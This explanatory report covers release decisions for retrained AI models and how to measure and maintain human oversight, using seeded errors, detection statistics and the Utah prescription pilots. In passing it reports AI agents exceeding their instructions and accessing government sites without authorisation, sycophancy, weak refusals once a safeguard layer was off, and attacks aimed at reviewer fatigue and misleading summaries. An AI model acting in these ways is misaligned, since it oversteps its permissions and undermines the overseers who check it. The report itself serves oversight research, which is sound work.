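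No one will learn how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in public. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model. If one of them reaches users with the same tendencies, the decision not to release Astra will only have delayed the harm.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company should not make this decision. A developer loses customers to rivals when it holds back a model, and some rivals may be less cautious. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. An outside regulator would have less to lose from a delay, but it would need access to the model, the tests and people who understand both. It could also mistakenly block useful models, which would hurt users.

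Outside testers can already influence a release without having the power to stop it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening when one layer of protection was switched off. Earlier models had refused more often in similar tests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full protection had always refused, so the testers had found a weakness in the backup protection that users would probably not have noticed. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

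A decision about public release can come too late when a company already uses the model internally. The week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. By then, it had introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, goes further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. People would then make a decision before a model that can act during training has a chance to cause harm.

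### Rules for systems that keep changing

Regulators traditionally approve a product in a fixed form and require a new review when it changes significantly. This works badly for software that its maker retrains every month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union both allow a developer to describe certain changes in advance.

Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The FDA's guidance on devices that use AI, first finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

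- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control those risks.

For example, the maker of scan-reading software might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to detect at least 90% of bleeds in a set of scans kept out of training, with no loss of accuracy on older scanners. Under the plan, the maker could release only versions that pass, and wouldn't need a new application to the FDA for each one. Using the software for a new purpose, such as finding tumours, would require a separate review.

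The FDA's reviewers approve a procedure for releasing models and do not inspect each model. The maker sets the pass marks before seeing the results, which makes a poor result harder to excuse when a launch date is close. But the plan protects patients only from harms that its tests measure. A plan for GPT-4o written before April 2025 might well have left out a test for sycophancy, and the update would then have passed.

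If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on the market, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires its developer to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. The Act sets no numerical limit, so the developer has to decide what evidence would show that a loop is under control. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would be a reasonable start.

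Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Changes that the developer planned at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. A developer can therefore retrain within limits that it set beforehand, as with the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

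The two systems differ in who checks those limits. The FDA reviews a change control plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems for employment, education and credit assess their own compliance, so the company again decides whether to release the model, though an authority can intervene later. These duties don't apply yet, and they would not automatically cover a general chatbot like ChatGPT, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

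### When updates arrive within an hour

Some systems leave almost no time for a release decision. TIDE, for example, gives its robot a new policy after every five successful attempts, which are far too few to measure the risk of a rare harm.

A large fleet produces evidence faster. Robin's whole fleet makes 5 million picks a day, so it would make 100,000 in about half an hour. Waymo's cars would need about 42 hours to complete 100,000 rides. If a person has to confirm each of Robin's failures, counting them takes longer than making the picks.

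When a model is updated every hour, people can still decide beforehand what an update may change, which automatic tests each version must pass and what will trigger a return to an earlier version. The FDA's guidance offers a legal model for this, since it allows for plans in which software installs updates automatically. People can also combine results from many versions. If 1,000 versions handle 100 cases each, the combined 100,000 cases can show that the versions are getting worse, though not which update is responsible.

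Frequent updates make rollback harder because the previous version may already contain the fault. OpenAI took about three days after the start of its April 2025 rollout to conclude that the update was a mistake. At one update an hour, it could have released about 70 more versions in that time, each potentially trained on users' reactions to the faulty ones. Engineers would then have to restore a version from before the fault and discard the data collected since.

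Automatic tests also can't replace people who use a model and notice something nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI's testers did this in 2025, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days. A company that wants such checks can collect data and retrain every hour but release a new version only once a day or once a month. Hourly releases are easier to justify for a robot that folds towels than for a car or a medical device, because a person can pick up a dropped towel and start again.

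## Testing the overseers and reducing supervision safely

Before an organisation reduces supervision, and again after each model update, it needs to know whether its overseers would catch the errors the model still makes. Tests of the model itself don't show this. The most direct test is to hide deliberate errors in the overseers' normal work and count how many they catch.

### A procedure for measuring oversight

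A full test has six steps:

1. Write down the harm that oversight should reduce and what counts as an error.
2. Collect seeded errors, along with outputs that experts have confirmed are correct.
3. Mix both into normal work at a realistic rate, and stop any seeded error that an overseer misses before it takes effect.
4. Record the share of errors noticed, the share of those fixed, the share of correct outputs spoiled and the time each check takes.
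5. Compare outcomes with and without the human check.
6. Repeat the test after each update to the system.

Calculating a detection rate requires agreement on what counts as an error. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study in which eight university tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors gave inconsistent feedback on the assistant's behaviour, noticed this and asked for a common standard. The researchers conclude that someone in charge has to set that standard, because a better interface can't supply it.

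The seeded errors should include kinds that people tend to overlook. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by hand-built agent teams, a content filter stopped the managing agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who originally labelled these runs usually blamed a different agent, so a set of seeded errors based only on their labels would omit this failure.

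The confirmed correct outputs are included to measure false overrides. If an overseer changes an ordinary output, nobody knows without further checking whether the change was correct.

A realistic error rate matters because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but it makes testing slow. At one seeded error per 100 cases, a test with 59 errors requires 5,900 cases, or 295 hours at three minutes per case. A team can share that work, but the result then measures the team as a whole and could hide one very weak reviewer. Seeding also makes errors more common, so overseers may do better in the test than they would without it. If one real output in 1,000 is wrong, adding one seeded error per 100 cases means that overseers encounter about 11 times as many errors.

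An organisation can leave a random share of low-stakes cases unreviewed and compare their outcomes with those of cases that humans reviewed. Showing that review cuts the error rate from 5% to 4% takes about 7,100 cases in each group. When leaving cases unreviewed would be dangerous, the organisation can store both the AI's original output and the overseer's final decision, then ask experts to judge them without knowing which is which.

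### Why counts of reviews and overrides mislead

The number of reviews shows how busy the overseers were, and a high approval rate can come from a good system or a careless reviewer. An override rate can also be close to the error rate by coincidence. If 5% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer who notices 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs would make 485 overrides. That is close to the 500 actual errors, but the overseer would have missed 300 of them.

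*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its outputs. This inference is reliable only over many cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to override in 50 cases. Over 300 cases that chance falls to 5%, so an absence of overrides is good evidence of a problem.

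Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for signs of fading attention, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. Shorter reviews can also mean that a reviewer has become more skilled, so they are a reason to run a seeded test but can't replace one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance. Review time may also stop being a useful measure once reviewers know it is tracked, since they can leave a screen open without reading it.

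### What a perfect score proves

If an overseer catches each seeded error independently with probability *d*, the chance of catching all *n* is *d*<sup>*n*</sup>. An overseer with a 95% detection rate has a 0.95<sup>59</sup> = 4.8% chance of catching all 59 of 59 seeded errors, and an overseer with a lower rate has a smaller chance. Catching all 59 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 95%.

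| Detection rate to demonstrate | Seeded errors needed if the overseer misses none | Seeded errors needed if the overseer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

This test is hard to pass, since even an overseer who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all 59. The organisation should decide beforehand how many errors to insert and how many misses to accept, because repeating the test until someone gets a perfect score would not show that the overseer is reliable.

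The calculation also assumes that the errors are varied. A test that inserts the same wrong dose fifty-nine times shows only whether someone can spot that dose. Whatever the number of errors, the result applies only to the kinds that were inserted.

Similar reasoning gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on an AI system's rate of harm after *n* clean cases. If each case has a probability *p* of a harmful error, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If reviewers notice only a share *d* of harmful errors, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*).

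### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in Utah in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot reduces supervision in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
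| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs written approval from the state.

If the physicians find no harmful errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases with none found, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. Both limits hold only if the physicians notice every harmful error. If they notice half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%.

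The agreement target doesn't remove this uncertainty. Even if physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 90%. Some of the agreement may also reflect automation bias, because the physicians review prescriptions the AI has already written. A stronger check would be to have outside dermatologists choose treatments from the same face scans and questionnaires without seeing the AI's choices. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company leaves room for outside checks by allowing state-vetted auditors to receive de-identified patient data for statistical validation.

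The first stage is too small to test the physicians through seeded errors alone, because at one seeded error per 50 prescriptions they would see only two. The company could give them more prepared cases separately, but the physicians would know that no real patient was involved.

In the third stage, an uncommon harm could go unnoticed for months. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are harmful. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and the physician would still have to recognise it as harmful. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but a patient whose treatment doesn't work may stop using the app without reporting anything.

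Another Utah pilot has stricter targets. Legion, whose AI handles prescription renewals, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. If physicians found no harmful errors in all 1,250 cases, the upper limit on the harmful error rate would be 0.24%.

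The right limit depends on the harm. Nolla says it started with acne partly because treatment is low risk. A limit of 0.6% may be acceptable if the usual harm is irritated skin, but it would be far too high for a drug whose misuse could kill.

### How much human review a system needs

In its last stage, the Utah pilot checks a fixed share of ordinary cases. An organisation can also use the AI's own confidence to decide which cases go to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human review this approach needs to reach a chosen level of reliability.

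Their example is a clinical audit. An AI agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how confident it is, and a person reviews the case if that confidence is below a threshold. If the agent handles a share *c* of cases alone and gets a share *a* of them right, and reviewers get a share *h* of the remaining cases right, the overall reliability is

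*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to check it. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so fewer correct answers went to a reviewer. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in workload.

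The review rates are not exact minimums, because both systems overshot the target. Their estimated reliabilities were 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5, partly because the researchers built in a safety margin. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the margin passed the final check, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. GLM-5.2 failed even with the margin. With 10.9% of cases under review, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower end of the interval was 72.5%.

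Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right, but no people reviewed cases in the study. They also calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be for each system to qualify. Sonnet 5 would need reviewers to be right at least 67.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 at least 80.5%. Referred cases are probably harder than average, so a hospital should measure its reviewers' accuracy on those cases before relying on the 90% figure.

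### Measuring the damage an overseer prevents

A seeded test can show that an overseer noticed an error and chose a sensible correction, but the work may still fail afterwards. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures the effect of an intervention by replaying an agent's work with and without it. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock records. The supervisors are also AI models, so the results don't measure human ability.

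A supervisor follows a recorded run and sees each irreversible action before it happens. It can replace one action per run, and it doesn't know whether the run would have failed. The researchers then restore the shop to its state just before that action. They let the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from the original action, and calculate

net damage prevented = success rate with the intervention − success rate without it − 5 points for interrupting

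Replaying the original action is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try, and a supervisor would otherwise get credit for those recoveries. When the researchers restarted failed runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

The test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain in success rate on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs | Net damage prevented |
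|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 points |

GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run but helped the least. In 81% of those interventions, it had the agent read something, such as a document or an order, usually early in the run. The agent could still make the same mistake afterward.

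GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw complete runs and knew that they had failed, compared with 30.6 points when it oversaw runs live. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear gap, so this may be particular to GPT-6.1 Sol. It is still a reason not to choose live overseers only for their skill at explaining past failures.

Most runs in the test were heading for failure, which would be unusual in a working business. After the interruption cost, GPT-6 Luna gained 27.9 points on each failing run and lost 0.8 on each successful one. If only 1% of runs were heading for failure, its average score would be

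0.01 × 27.9 − 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ −0.5 points

On those terms, the business would be slightly better off without this supervisor.

The method could also test people who oversee software agents, if engineers can restore the software to an earlier state. It can't test physicians or safety drivers on real cases, because nobody can return a patient or a busy road to an earlier state.

### Keeping overseers able to catch errors

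Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that prolonged oversight of AI weakens the attention and skill the job requires. They list many possible remedies but don't test them, and the evidence for the main ones is uneven.

| Remedy | What researchers have tested | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better chosen requests | In Yan's study, people who saw only escalated actions still approved 46% of the overreach | How much detection improves when requests are rare and well explained |
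| Rotation and breaks | In Mackworth's experiment, people missed more signals after the first half hour | Whether rotation helps people catch more AI errors |
| Practice without the system | Studies of skill loss among doctors who use AI disagree | Whether practice prevents any loss |
| Clearer displays | Fuller information helped people block unsafe requests in one experiment, but a redesigned display barely changed accuracy in another | Whether any benefit lasts for months |

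The argument for sending reviewers fewer requests is that their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. Suppose one coding tool requests approval for every action, while another requests it for only a few, which include 60% of the dangerous ones. At the rates Anthropic measured, the first tool's reviewer would block about 5% of dangerous actions (the late-session rate), and the second tool's reviewer would block 60% × 17% (the early-session rate), or about 10%. Since 10% is still poor, the requests also have to show reviewers what they need to know.

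*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue in reviewers or to present harmful actions in harmless-looking summaries. Some seeded errors should therefore come after a long series of routine requests.

A company that already uses seeded errors could test rotation with little extra work by assigning shift lengths at random and comparing detection rates. It could check whether overseers are losing skill by occasionally asking them to find seeded errors without the AI's help, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people record their own view before seeing the AI's, but this gave physicians little protection in the heart-sound experiment.

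In the three-month interface study, Faas and colleagues examined how oversight felt to the people doing it. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week from an assistant that 159 students used. At a workshop after six weeks, tutors called the task boring and repetitive, and most doubted that their feedback had any effect. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, and an update to the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' feedback.

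After about three weeks with the changes, the tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. They still doubted that their work mattered, perhaps because the researchers had updated the assistant with their feedback only once. The researchers did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so the study can't show whether more interesting work made them better overseers. The filter could even make errors harder to measure, because the error rate in conversations that tutors pick out of interest won't represent the rest. A team that uses such a filter should also assign each reviewer some conversations at random.

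### When to return to closer supervision

An organisation should decide what will bring back closer supervision before it relaxes any checks, while nobody yet has a bad result to explain away. Any of these events should be enough:

- the system causes a serious harm, or only luck prevents one;
- the overseers' detection rate on seeded errors falls below the agreed minimum;
- reviewers find more than a set number of errors in a random sample;
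- the model, its tools or the kinds of cases it handles change significantly;
- cases wait so long for review that a correction would come too late.

The error limit for random samples is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. Suppose a team expects 1% of outputs to be wrong and carefully checks 300 a month, so it expects three errors. If it returns to full review whenever it finds seven or more, it will do so unnecessarily about once every 30 months. If the error rate triples, it has about an 80% chance of noticing in the first month. These figures assume that the checkers find every error in the sample, so the team also needs seeded tests.

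Chatrath and colleagues propose letting an organisation reuse its records, without new tests, if only the reliability target or the cost of review has changed. If the agent, its tools or its cases have changed in a way that matters, the organisation would have to run the agent again and repeat the check on the new results.

The response to a missed seeded error should depend on the cause. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, rotation or retraining for the overseer. But even someone who catches 95% of errors will miss one in 20, so a single miss is weak evidence about that person's performance. If the whole team's detection rate has fallen, rotating individuals may not be enough, and the AI should do less on its own until the team has found the reason.

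Restoring closer supervision also takes staff, and a company that has moved its reviewers to other jobs can't do it right away. Its plan should list the cases the system will stop handling until enough people are available to check them.
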